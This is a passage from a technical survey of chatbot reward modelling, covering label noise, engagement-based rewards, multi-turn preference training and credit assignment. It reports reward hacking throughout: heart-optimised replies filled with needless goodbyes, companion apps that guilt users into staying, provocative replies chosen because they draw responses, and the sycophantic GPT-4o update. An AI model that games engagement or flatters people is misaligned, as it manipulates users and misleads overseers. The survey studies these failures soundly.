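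Meta also tried GPT-4 as an LLM judge on the same helpfulness test, where it scored 58.6%. Meta's own model scored 4.6 points higher, after the company had collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for helpfulness and safety. The team considered such gains worthwhile and wrote that, other things being equal, a more accurate reward model directly improves the chatbot.

Accuracy also depends on who supplies the labels. For InstructGPT, OpenAI divided its labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models were 72.4% accurate on labellers in the training groups and 69.6% accurate on the group left out. This 2.8-point drop is about as large as the gain from nearly three doublings of Anthropic's data. Anthropic relied on a small group of prolific workers, so its models might also have been less accurate on new workers' choices.

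People agreed with each other more often in OpenAI's projects than in Anthropic's. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and labellers and researchers in the summary project agreed 77% of the time. OpenAI chose its InstructGPT labellers with a screening test and gave them detailed instructions, whereas Anthropic let workers decide what counted as helpful. The tasks were also different, so the figures don't show how much disagreement Anthropic could have removed with better instructions.

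DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow provides some evidence that more specific questions help. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter preference reward model on about 73,000 comparisons. A second reward model estimated whether Sparrow had broken a particular rule, such as the one against offering financial advice, at any point in a conversation. Because this model judged the whole dialogue, they measured its performance by ROC AUC rather than pairwise accuracy.

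The test used 538 conversations in which people had tried to make a chatbot break a specific rule, with 70% of them set aside for training. The model that considered each rule separately had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for a classifier that predicted only whether the conversation broke any rule. With half the training data, the figures were 0.81 and 0.69. Doubling the data added 0.04 for the first model and 0.08 for the second, while considering rules separately added 0.08 with all the training data and 0.12 with half. The two models produced their answers in different ways, which may explain part of the difference between them. The test set had only about 160 conversations.

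Annotators also agreed more when the questions were specific. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.53 for judgments of specific harms and 0.37 for judgments of harm in general. A developer with a limited budget may gain more from rewriting a vague question than from collecting more answers to it.

### Noise in the public data

Anthropic published its comparisons, usually called HH-RLHF, and other researchers have tried to estimate how many of the labels are wrong, with widely varying results. *RLTHF* (2025), a paper on directing human annotators to the most useful examples, reports that a reward model trained on all the original labels disagreed with 25% of them. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the noise at 39%, based on a statistical method that flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples.

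The higher figure can't be the share of labels that are wrong at random. If it were, even a perfect reward model would match only 61% of the labels, yet Meta's models matched 72.0% of Anthropic's helpfulness labels and 74.7% of its harmlessness labels. Either the method flags many correct labels, or many of the labeling errors follow patterns that a reward model can learn.

The 25% figure also needs care because any reward model that is 75% accurate disagrees with a quarter of the labels, whether or not those labels are mistakes. But the *RLTHF* team then reversed the disputed labels and used direct preference optimisation to train policies on both versions of the data. The policy trained on the reversed labels did better, which the team took as a sign that reversal had corrected more labels than it spoiled. That is likely, but the policy may have benefited from more consistent labels, since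 after the reversal they all agreed with one reward model.

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports a less direct test, in which researchers reversed some of the labels in several datasets and retrained their reward models. As they reversed more labels, the predicted probabilities moved towards 50% sooner on Anthropic's data than on most of the others. The researchers suggest that Anthropic's data was noisier to begin with. They also found that its paired replies were much more similar to each other than those in UltraFeedback, another preference dataset. Similar replies would make predictions less certain even if every label were right.

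Some disputed labels reflect real differences in taste. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples in two other preference datasets, but outright mistakes explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. Anthropic's public data can't be analyzed this way because it has only one label per pair. Reversing a minority label in such data may correct a mistake or erase the only record of what some users want.

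*Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of methods for cleaning preference data, judges each method by the policies that result from it, because nobody has a set of known correct labels for these preferences. It recommends building a dataset in which people have verified at least some of the labels, so that others can measure the accuracy of the cleaning directly.

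## Chai, 2023, and Meta, 2025: rewards learned from what users do

Annotators' labels cost money, and annotators may not share users' tastes. Users show what they like during ordinary use. They stop replying, ask for another answer, tap a heart or complain in their next message, and a developer can record millions of these actions at almost no cost. But people do these things for many reasons besides the quality of a reply.

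### Chai's labels and reward models

Chai runs an app in which people chat with characters who act as friends, mentors or figures from fiction. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how the company trained reward models on its users' behaviour. Suppose a conversation has $N$ exchanges, each a user's message followed by the chatbot's reply. After reply $i$, the user sends $N-i$ more messages. The first label counts a reply as engaging if at least $K$ messages follow it:

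$$y_i^{\text{continue}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } N - i \ge K \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The published formula puts one reply in both classes, so this version follows the paper's definition in words. With five exchanges and $K=2$, the first three replies count as engaging and the last two do not.

Users can also press a button to get a different reply. If $G_i$ is 1 when the user pressed it after reply $i$ and 0 otherwise, the second label is

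$$y_i^{\text{no retry}} = 1 - G_i.$$

The third label is the product of the other two, so it equals 1 only if the user kept the reply and went on talking.

Individual labels are often wrong. If a user leaves to catch a train, the last two replies are labeled failures, however good they were. But Chai had many labels, because its dataset contains 50 million partial conversations. Each ends with a reply from the chatbot, so a conversation with ten replies appears ten times. Chai's labels can differ from one turn to the next, whereas the Montreal team gave every turn of a conversation the same rating.

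The reward models were versions of GPT-2 with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, small even for 2023. Irvine and colleagues trained them as classifiers that estimate the probability of a label of 1 from the reply and the recent conversation, without using comparisons between replies. The chatbot was GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, which the team had fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it dull. In most tests the team used best-of-4 selection.

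### The live tests

Irvine and colleagues published no held-out accuracy for these reward models. They used the loss on validation data to decide when to stop training, but they judged each model by testing it on real users. They randomly assigned users to the chatbot with or without a reward model and measured the average number of messages per conversation, usually over 12 hours. They left out conversations of more than 100 messages, because a few very long ones would have made the average unstable.

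The percentage gain in conversation length rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of training rows $D$, where a row is one reply with its history:

$$\text{gain} \approx 11.4\,\log_{10} D - 50.3$$

Each doubling of the data therefore added about 3.4 points. Another 14 points came at eight million rows, when the team switched the reward model's input from the last three exchanges to the last 256 tokens of the conversation. With a reward model trained on 24 million rows, conversations were about 50% longer than without one.

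The longer input may not account for the whole jump, because the paper also attributes the jump to tuning both the input and the label. In a separate test, increasing the input from 128 to 256 tokens lengthened conversations by only 2.7%, and increasing it further to 512 made no measurable difference.

Increasing the number of parameters tenfold added 5.0 points, less than half of what a tenfold increase in data added. Bai and colleagues measured something quite different, but the coefficients they fitted to Anthropic's accuracies for parameters and data have nearly the same ratio.

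Choosing from more candidates also lengthened conversations, by 6.9% with best-of-8 and 13.6% with best-of-16, compared with best-of-4. Under the normal model in the worked calculation, the gain from best-of-16 should be 1.9 times the gain from best-of-8, and it was 2.0 times. But an artificial delay of two seconds shortened conversations by 6.1%, almost enough to cancel the gain from eight candidates, and the team stayed with four.

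The most informative test lasted 30 days and compared the three labels on separate groups of new users. Retention here means the share of users who were still using the app on day 30, and all the figures are changes relative to having no reward model:

| Label | Conversation length | Retries | 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% (± 4.4) |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% (± 4.5) |
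| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% (± 4.5) |

If 10% of users had stayed without a reward model, a gain of 30.3% would mean that 13% stayed when one was used. The gap between the last two labels is close to the margin of error, so their order is uncertain. Surprisingly, the first label produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. A developer who had tested for only 12 hours would have chosen it. The paper's table gives little support for the claim in its abstract that longer conversations translate into higher retention.

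The reward model also lengthened conversations with a chatbot it had not been built for. The increase was about 33% with a version of GPT-J that other developers had fine-tuned, compared with 37% with Chai's own version.

### Meta's model of Love reactions

Users of Meta's AI assistant can attach a heart, called a Love reaction, to a reply. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose this signal partly because it correlated with users staying active. Among new users, an increase of ten percentage points in the share of replies with hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for a thumbs-up. These are correlations, and people who already like a product may give more hearts.

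About one reply in 1,000 receives a heart. The team built a training set of a million examples, 10% of them with hearts, and trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to predict whether a reply would get one. On later conversations, the model's ROC AUC was 0.85. As with the Montreal reward model, much of that score may reflect the situation rather than the reply, since hearts are more common in companionship, recommendations and personal writing.

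Han and colleagues tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained on unpaired labels. They took Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, kept one reply at random from each pair, and labelled it good if it had won and bad if it had lost. A classifier trained on these single replies was about 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than a Bradley–Terry model trained on the full pairs, and the gap narrowed with more data. This is encouraging for Chai's method as well, though the experiment used annotators' choices rather than users' noisier actions.

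The team then averaged the model's scores over a fixed set of 10,000 prompts for each of ten versions of the assistant, and compared the averages with the changes in the rate of hearts in live tests. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the 95% interval is about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the lower end would be useful for deciding which version to release. Averaging over thousands of prompts removes most of the error in individual scores, so a model can predict the average well and still be mediocre at choosing between two replies. Also, none of the ten versions had been trained directly to raise the score.

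### Optimising harder for hearts

Han and colleagues next trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter assistant. The weights were 0.7 on the helpfulness reward and 0.3 on the safety reward for all three, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Average predicted chance of a heart | Change in live rate of hearts | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
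|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0221 | Baseline | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 0.0260 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.0293 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

At the highest weight, a million replies would receive about 1,280 hearts instead of 1,000. The predicted chance of a heart rose by 18% and 33% for the two trained versions, and both increases are within the confidence intervals of the live results, so the reward model still predicted hearts reasonably well.

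The replies changed in less welcome ways. They became more cheerful, contained about half as many follow-up questions and included goodbyes too often. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant exchange, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to receive a heart. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times and the assistant answered every message with a farewell.

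Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but percentage changes in a Bradley–Terry score mean little because the score's zero point is arbitrary. If the scores are calibrated, the difference of 0.25 points means that people would prefer the baseline's reply to the most heavily optimised version's about 56% of the time.

The score and the number of hearts rose together, unlike in the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, so a more accurate model of hearts would not have solved the problem. The company's researchers do not claim that hearts measure satisfaction directly. They limited the damage by choosing the smaller weight, and they suggest that future training reward hearts only when a reply also has a high helpfulness score.

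### WildReward: learning from the next message

A follow-up message can be more specific than a heart. "I asked for Python" shows that the reply was bad and why. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) extracted such reactions from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% expressed no opinion of the previous reply, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

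An open language model, gpt-oss-120b, sorted the messages into five categories: rejection, correction, positive engagement, satisfaction and unclear. The team discarded most of the unclear messages, which left 186,000 labelled replies. Some of the labels may reflect the language model's assessment more than the user's, because its instructions allowed it to judge for itself whether a reply was good or bad when the user's message was unclear.

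Users also complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues used the language model to find such complaints and corrected only 572 labels. When they left this step out, the accuracy of a four-billion-parameter reward model fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on pairs where refusal was the right answer. Systematic errors can evidently do a lot of harm even when they make up a small share of the data.

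The remaining labels have an order, from 1 for rejection to 4 for satisfaction. The reward model estimates the probability that the label $y$ exceeds each of the first three levels, and its score is the expected label:

$$R(x) = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3)$$

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. The eight-billion-parameter version did well on some benchmarks and poorly on others:

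| Test | WildReward, 8 billion parameters | Best of eight conventional reward models |
|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench* | 86.0% | 95.1% |
| *RM-Bench*, Hard | 69.7% | 62.8% |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5% | 64.6% |
| PPE, correct answers | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| JudgeBench | 66.0% | 70.2% |

The two wins came on tests that favor correctness over style, which makes sense if users complain about long, wrong answers. But the competing models date from 2024, and the best model on the Hard condition now scores above 90%. The number of users mattered as well as the amount of data. With training sets of equal size, taking the labels from ten times as many people gave better reward models.

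WildReward was well calibrated. After fitting a rescaling on half of the test pairs, Peng and colleagues measured an expected calibration error of 2.8% on the other half, against 8.8% for ArmoRM, an older reward model and the only other one whose calibration they report. On the half of the pairs with the widest score differences, WildReward was right 87% of the time, compared with 77% to 78% on all pairs. It also had a higher ROC AUC than the conventional models at separating well-received from badly received replies across different conversations. This is expected, because labels on single replies fix the offset that pairwise training leaves undetermined.

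Peng and colleagues then used WildReward to train an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 policy by direct preference optimisation on freshly generated replies. The policy's score on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 33.1% to 41.3%. Training with ArmoRM instead raised it to 37.9%, although ArmoRM does better on *RewardBench*. An LLM judged the replies, so the result does not show that users would notice the difference.

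### Engagement is not quality

All these methods face the objection that people can respond to a reply without benefiting from it. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tested this objection on Meta's BlenderBot, using 3.1 million of its messages to the public. They trained a separate classifier to predict each of several user reactions and used its scores to choose the best of 20 candidate replies. Crowdworkers then compared the chosen replies with the ordinary chatbot's, and GPT-3.5 checked them for bad behaviour.

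| Reaction that the classifier predicts | Classifier accuracy | Wins minus losses | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary chatbot) | – | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| The user replies | 67.8% | −1.0 points | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The user writes at least 20 words | 76.1% | +12.0 points | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| At least 5 words, not negative | 60.3% | +8.5 points | 13.0% | 6.0% |
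| At least 5 words, joyful | 67.5% | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6.0% |

The label "the user replies" is Chai's first label with $K=1$. Selecting for it gave the highest share of controversial replies, and crowdworkers liked the replies no better than the ordinary chatbot's. Pang and colleagues suggest that controversial replies provoke people into replying. With 200 replies per row, the increases in controversial and unfriendly replies could be due to chance. The fall in controversial replies from 17.0% to 8.5% when the team selected for joy is more certain.

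A classifier's accuracy was a poor guide to whether it would improve the chatbot. The classifier for non-negative messages improved the chatbot despite being right only 60.3% of the time on balanced data, while the classifier for whether the user replied was more accurate but did not improve it.

People may also keep talking because a chatbot pressures them to stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) said goodbye 200 times to characters on each of several companion apps. On the five commercial apps, 37.4% of the replies used guilt, pleading or a hint of something still to come to keep the user from leaving. Chai had the lowest rate of the five, at 13.5%. The audit does not show what caused these replies, so it is not evidence against Chai's reward model in particular.

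In an experiment with 1,161 people, a polite farewell from the chatbot led to an average of 0.23 further messages, while "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" led to 3.60. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the extra messages. Under Chai's first label, the reply that delayed the user's departure would count as a success.

Irvine and colleagues argue that a chatbot made for entertainment should be engaging, and that users who enjoy it will talk longer and come back. Their retention results partly support this, because returning after a month is better evidence of satisfaction than answering one more message, though people can also return to things they would rather give up.

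### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment, so the episode does not show how much harm the ratings did by themselves.

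Before release, offline evaluations were positive, and users in a small live test liked the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

This case is a warning about live tests as well as reward models. Chai's method of judging a reward model by its effect on users avoids the gap between offline accuracy and real use, but it fails if the measured effect is short-term approval. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In its later account, it also promised to test for sycophancy, to take hands-on testing more seriously and to block a release over bad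 behaviour even when live tests look good.

Long-term satisfaction is a better target, but Han and colleagues warn that distant outcomes such as retention are much harder to predict from a reply than hearts are. A practical compromise is to train on quick signals and use retention to choose among the results, as Chai did in its 30-day test.

### Meta's social chatbots, 2024 to 2025

Meta gave user behaviour a smaller role in training the characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that signals such as whether the user continued the chat within ten minutes remained noisy even after heavy filtering. The team used two of these signals to help select training examples and relied on annotators' comparisons for the main reward.

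Those comparisons were noisy too. In one experiment, three annotators judged each pair, and the team trained a reward model on the pairs with unanimous labels. On test pairs where all three annotators agreed, the model's accuracy rose from 66.8% to 70.9%. When the team tested against one randomly chosen annotator's label per pair, accuracy stayed at 59.0%, so a developer with only one label per pair would have seen no improvement from the training.

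Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement, the exception being version 12. A reward model trained on user traffic scored version 12's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, the highest figure in the series, but a second reward model, trained on internal conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a large disagreement between the two models as a warning and try to keep the predicted win rate below 65%. Later versions stayed within that limit, and engagement rose again. These checks can catch a policy that exploits errors in predicting engagement, but not one that gains engagement by provoking or flattering people.

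## Education Dialogue, 2024: judging whole conversations instead of single replies

Hearts and annotators' choices usually apply to single replies, and most of the policies described so far learned one reply at a time. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) argue that even a careful rater can misjudge a reply seen without the rest of the conversation. For example, a rater can't judge a clarifying question before seeing how the user responds and how the chatbot uses that response. Similarly, a seller's very high opening price looks like a mistake but may be part of a strategy that succeeds later. The team therefore asked for one preference between each pair of finished conversations and worked out how to train every reply on it.

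### From one preference to a value for each turn

A conversation starts from a context, such as the topic of a lesson, and lasts for $H$ turns. The state $x_h$ is everything written before the policy's $h$-th reply, $y_h$. The user then responds, and adding both messages to $x_h$ gives the next state, $x_{h+1}$. The policy influences the user's response but doesn't control it. The label compares only the two complete conversations, $x_{H+1}$ and $x'_{H+1}$.

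The Bradley–Terry loss works as before, except that the items are now whole conversations, and the resulting reward model gives each one a score $r(x_{H+1})$. The value of a reply is the average final score of the conversations that could follow it:

$$Q^{\pi}(x_h, y_h) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r(x_{H+1}) \mid x_h, y_h\big]$$

(The full version also subtracts a KL penalty for each remaining turn.) The value of the state, $V^{\pi}(x_h)$, is the average of $Q$ over the replies the policy might give at that point. The difference $Q - V$ is the reply's advantage, and training makes replies with a positive advantage more probable.

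Suppose a user asks for a dinner recipe without mentioning that she is a vegetarian. If the policy answers at once, the conversation ends with a score of 2 in 60% of cases and −1 in the rest, an average of 0.8. If it first asks about her diet, the average is 1.7. If the policy asks one time in ten, the state's value is 0.89, so asking has an advantage of 0.81 and answering at once has an advantage of −0.09. The policy learns to ask, although nobody labelled the question itself. These values hold only for the current policy, and asking would have a much lower value if the policy ignored the user's answer.

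The reward model's offset is still free for each context, but it raises $Q$ and $V$ equally and drops out of the advantage.

There are too many possible continuations to average over, so a second network learns to predict $V$ from the unfinished conversation. The training algorithm then estimates each reply's advantage by comparing these predictions with what happened later in the conversation.

### A simulated classroom

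Shani and colleagues prompted Google's Gemini Ultra to write lessons in which a teacher explains a topic such as photosynthesis or the French Revolution. Each student has a preferred way of learning, such as lectures, discussion, practical activities or stories, which the teacher doesn't know in advance. The student may become rude or anxious if the teacher uses a different one. The team fine-tuned one model from Google's T5 family on these lessons to play the teacher (the policy) and another to play the student. They used T5 models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters.

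Gemini Ultra also compared finished lessons to provide the preference data. It was instructed to favour lessons with clear, enthusiastic teaching and students who felt free to ask questions and disagree.

The team compared this approach with two single-turn baselines. Both start from two alternative teacher replies to the same conversation history. In "single-turn-reward", Gemini read the two replies and predicted which would lead to a better lesson. In "single-turn-value", the simulated teacher and student continued both conversations to the end, and Gemini compared the finished lessons.

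In the main test, Gemini Ultra judged 1,000 conversations for each comparison. Here "single-turn RLHF" refers to the first baseline, and MTPO-τ is a method that learns from preferences without a scalar reward:

| Comparison | Win rate, 770 million parameters | Win rate, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn RLHF against the fine-tuned starting policy | 79.4% | 70.5% |
| Whole-conversation RLHF against the starting policy | 83.6% | 89.9% |
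| Whole-conversation RLHF against single-turn RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO-τ against single-turn RLHF | 72.3% | 93% or 95% |
| MTPO-τ against whole-conversation RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |

(The published table has two entries for the same comparison, and they imply 93.1% and 95.1%.)

The 54.8% is weak evidence. Sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about 52% to 58%, and results also vary between training runs. In a separate comparison with three runs per method and a smaller judge, whole-conversation RLHF won 60.1% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 6 points between pairs of runs. Variation of that size can't explain the 82.0%, which is too far from 50%. The larger reward model may have been better at judging long conversations, but the experiment did not test this.

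Continuing the conversations to the end before labeling did not improve the single-turn method. In the three-run comparison, RLHF with the single-turn-value labels won 48.5% of the time against RLHF with the single-turn-reward labels, and it lost to whole-conversation RLHF 59.2% of the time. Shani and colleagues point out that single-turn-value labels reflect how conversations continue under the old policy, so they become biased as the policy changes. Like last-turn comparisons, these labels also don't cover the history that the two conversations share.

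### Learning from preferences without a score

MTPO, short for multi-turn preference optimisation, replaces the reward model with a preference model. This model reads two finished conversations and estimates the probability that the first is better. During training, the policy writes two conversations from the same context, and each serves as the other's opponent. The value of a reply is now the chance that the conversation will win:

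$$Q^{\pi,\pi'}(x_h, y_h) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[P(x_{H+1} \succ \pi') \mid x_h, y_h\big]$$

This again leaves out the KL penalty. The opponent $\pi'$ starts from the beginning of the conversation, not from $x_h$, so a reply at turn five has to lead to a conversation that beats conversations with quite different openings.

The goal is a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, after allowing for the KL penalty. Shani and colleagues prove that MTPO converges to one when it can store a separate probability for every reply in every state. Their version for language models only approximates this. MTPO-τ uses a mixture of the current and starting policies in the comparisons, which they think keeps the two conversations from becoming too similar.

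Direct preferences have two possible advantages over a scalar reward. They can represent cyclic preferences, which scores can't. They also compare each conversation with what the current policy would otherwise produce, while a scalar reward model keeps applying a scale learned from the starting policy's conversations. But the preference model doesn't change during training, so it can still misjudge unfamiliar conversations.

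The direct approach also needs good labels. When Shani and colleagues applied a similar method to the single-turn-reward labels, the resulting policy won only 37.2% of the time against ordinary RLHF on the same kind of labels. They suggest that their method optimised an inaccurate preference model more thoroughly, while RLHF stayed closer to the starting policy.

A second experiment had a known goal. In Car Dealer, the policy tries to sell a car to a simulated customer for as much as possible, and the reward is the sale price. The team computed preferences from the prices with the Bradley–Terry formula and ran each method five times:

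| Source of feedback during training | Scalar reward | MTPO |
|---|---|---|
| True prices, or preferences computed from them | 58.4 | 57.1 |
| A model learned from preference data | 53.2 | 58.6 |

The margins of error are 0.3 or less. MTPO came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on the true price, although it used only preferences. With learned models, it achieved a price about 10% higher than RLHF. Cyclic preferences can't explain this gain, because preferences computed from prices contain no cycles. The team tentatively attributes it to the preference model generalising better than the reward model.

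### Simulated students and real users

Gemini wrote the lessons, supplied the labels and judged the main results, so the win rates measure how well each policy met Gemini's preferences. Shani and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and acknowledge that the models were small and the environments artificial. But using machine labels avoided the cost of human comparisons, as do Li and colleagues' synthetic pairs.

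The judge in Education Dialogue also applied the same standard to every student. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, found that whole-conversation RLHF could produce a teacher who insisted on practical activities after the student had asked for stories. They added a reward at every turn for learning about the student. A classifier reads the conversation and estimates the probability $p_t(u^*)$ of the student's true learning style $u^*$, and the extra reward is the increase:

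$$p_{t+1}(u^*) - p_t(u^*)$$

Over a conversation, these increases add up to the final probability minus the initial one, so making a conversation longer does not by itself earn the policy more reward. When Wan and colleagues instead rewarded the probability itself at every turn, conversations went on too long.

The policy trained on the increases learned to ask about the student's preferences in its first message. Another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, judged it more personal than the RLHF baseline in 75% of comparisons but better overall in only 40%. A version that used the logarithm of the probability was judged more personal in 74% of comparisons and better overall in 57.5%.

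*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) had more success with playing conversations out. After each candidate reply, a language model played the user for the next few turns, and the reply's reward was the average score of the resulting conversations. The score combined task success, a length penalty and a judge's rating of how interactive the conversation was. In a document-editing test, looking ahead worked better than rewarding only the immediate reply, and two turns were enough to justify the extra computing. Looking ahead helped here but not in the classroom, perhaps because the immediate rewards here ignored the future, whereas Gemini was instructed to consider it for the classroom study's single-turn-reward baseline.

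In a separate test, the eight-billion-parameter CollabLLM policy asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model. But it also asked on 28% of clear questions, up from 10%. When 201 people wrote documents with an assistant in a study, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4%, although one complaint was that it asked for information the user had already given.

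Training with a simulated user doesn't always help real ones. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of a three-billion-parameter policy with different simulators and gave each conversation a single score at the end. When the simulator was a language model prompted to act like a user, the policy's average score with that simulator rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But the 283 people in a later comparison preferred the trained policy's replies to the original's 50.6% of the time (95% interval 46.5% to 54.9%).

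A simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages produced a policy that won 58.1% of the time (54.3% to 61.8%). Larger fine-tuned simulators improved the policy further on a benchmark, while larger role-playing ones gave no significant improvement. The student in Education Dialogue learned from lessons that Gemini had written, so it is closer to the role-playing kind. The 82% win rate could therefore be much lower with real students. However, CollabLLM also used a role-playing simulator, and real users still benefited. The two studies used different policies, rewards and training methods, so the simulator may not be the only reason for the difference.

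Training over several turns does not prevent over-optimisation either. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues trained a counselling policy with a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The policy wrote up to four replies in conversation with a simulated patient, and its reward was the average score of those replies. As in their single-turn training, its result on an independent counselling benchmark rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. The benchmark result stayed high when another language model regularly looked for bad habits, such as asking several questions at once, and added penalties for them. This reward model scored each reply in context, so the experiment does not show whether a model trained to compare whole conversations would be harder to exploit.

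### Dividing one score among the turns

Training on whole conversations still requires a way to divide credit among the turns. The simplest method, used in *One Model, All Roles* (2026), is to give every turn the same final reward. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) calls this signal "temporally flat", because a useful question, a mistake and the later correction all receive the same credit. The Montreal team's regression on final ratings had the same weakness. If every conversation in a GRPO group gets the same final reward, the policy learns nothing from that group.

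Comparing several replies from the same history at every turn would be more precise, but *MICA* (2026), a paper on emotional support dialogue, notes that the number of conversations grows exponentially with the number of turns. Four replies at each of five turns would require $4^5 = 1{,}024$ conversations.

Another option is to divide the session's score among its turns before training the policy. *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation with Local Implicit Multimodal Feedback* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) does this with GELI, a method that learns turn scores that add up to the session's score, guided by signals such as the listener's facial expression. Developers have to design by hand the function that turns these signals into rewards. A follow-up, *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback via Large Language Model Multimodal Reward Decomposition*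 (Lee and colleagues, 2025), introduces LLM-GELI, which uses a language model to divide the score instead.

Their data came from CANDOR, a collection of 1,656 video conversations between people. The conversations average 31 minutes and 159 turns, and afterwards the participants rated how positive or negative they had felt. OpenAI's o3-mini received the transcript and one participant's rating, with instructions to divide the rating among the other speaker's utterances. It could give an utterance a positive, negative or zero share, but the shares had to add up to the rating:

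$$\sum_{t} r_t = R$$

The prompt specifies this sum but can't guarantee it. A second version of the prompt also described the listener's expression, gaze and tone of voice at each utterance.

Lee and colleagues then trained a small reward model, by minimising squared error, to predict each utterance's share from the text alone. This distilled model is much cheaper to run than o3-mini and doesn't need a final rating or a video. They used it to train a Llama 2 policy by reinforcement learning.

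The baselines included GELI and three older ways of dividing a score among turns. IRCR spreads it evenly, RUDDER credits each step with the change it causes in the predicted final score, and RRD fits the shares by regression on random samples of turns. Two other baselines used only the sentiment of the language or only the listener's facial expression, without the session rating.

To test the division, Lee and colleagues added up the predicted shares and compared the total with the actual rating. The mean squared error was 24 for the version with video descriptions and 25 for the text-only version, compared with 172 for RRD and 245 for always predicting the average. An error of 24 would mean that the model explained about 90% of the variance in ratings, compared with 3% in Montreal and 10% for Fang's best model. It is hard to believe a text-only model can predict people's feelings so well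 in new conversations. The error may be this low because o3-mini had seen the ratings. A low error also doesn't show that the right turns received the credit, since dividing a known rating evenly among the turns would give an error of zero.

For the human evaluation, crowd workers read conversation histories with replies from the different policies and chose the policies that best met each of nine criteria. They also evaluated replies on SODA, a set of synthetic social conversations, and ESConv, a set of real emotional support conversations. The table shows how often they chose each policy as one they would talk to again, and how often they found its replies sensible:

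| Policy | CANDOR, talk again | CANDOR, sensible | SODA, talk again | ESConv, talk again | ESConv, sensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 without this training | 16.3% | 94.3% | 5.3% | 17.1% | 92.0% |
| RRD | 2.3% | 69.0% | 1.3% | 12.0% | 62.0% |
| GELI | 23.3% | 87.0% | 6.3% | 31.1% | 92.0% |
| LLM-GELI, text only | 20.0% | 93.7% | 3.7% | 31.1% | 83.0% |
| LLM-GELI, with video descriptions | 21.3% | 94.7% | 6.3% | 39.9% | 77.0% |

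LLM-GELI's main practical benefit is that it doesn't need the hand-designed function, and it did about as well as GELI on CANDOR. On the emotional support conversations, the version with video descriptions was the most popular, but workers found its replies sensible much less often than the original model's. The text-only version did not improve on Llama 2 in the synthetic conversations.

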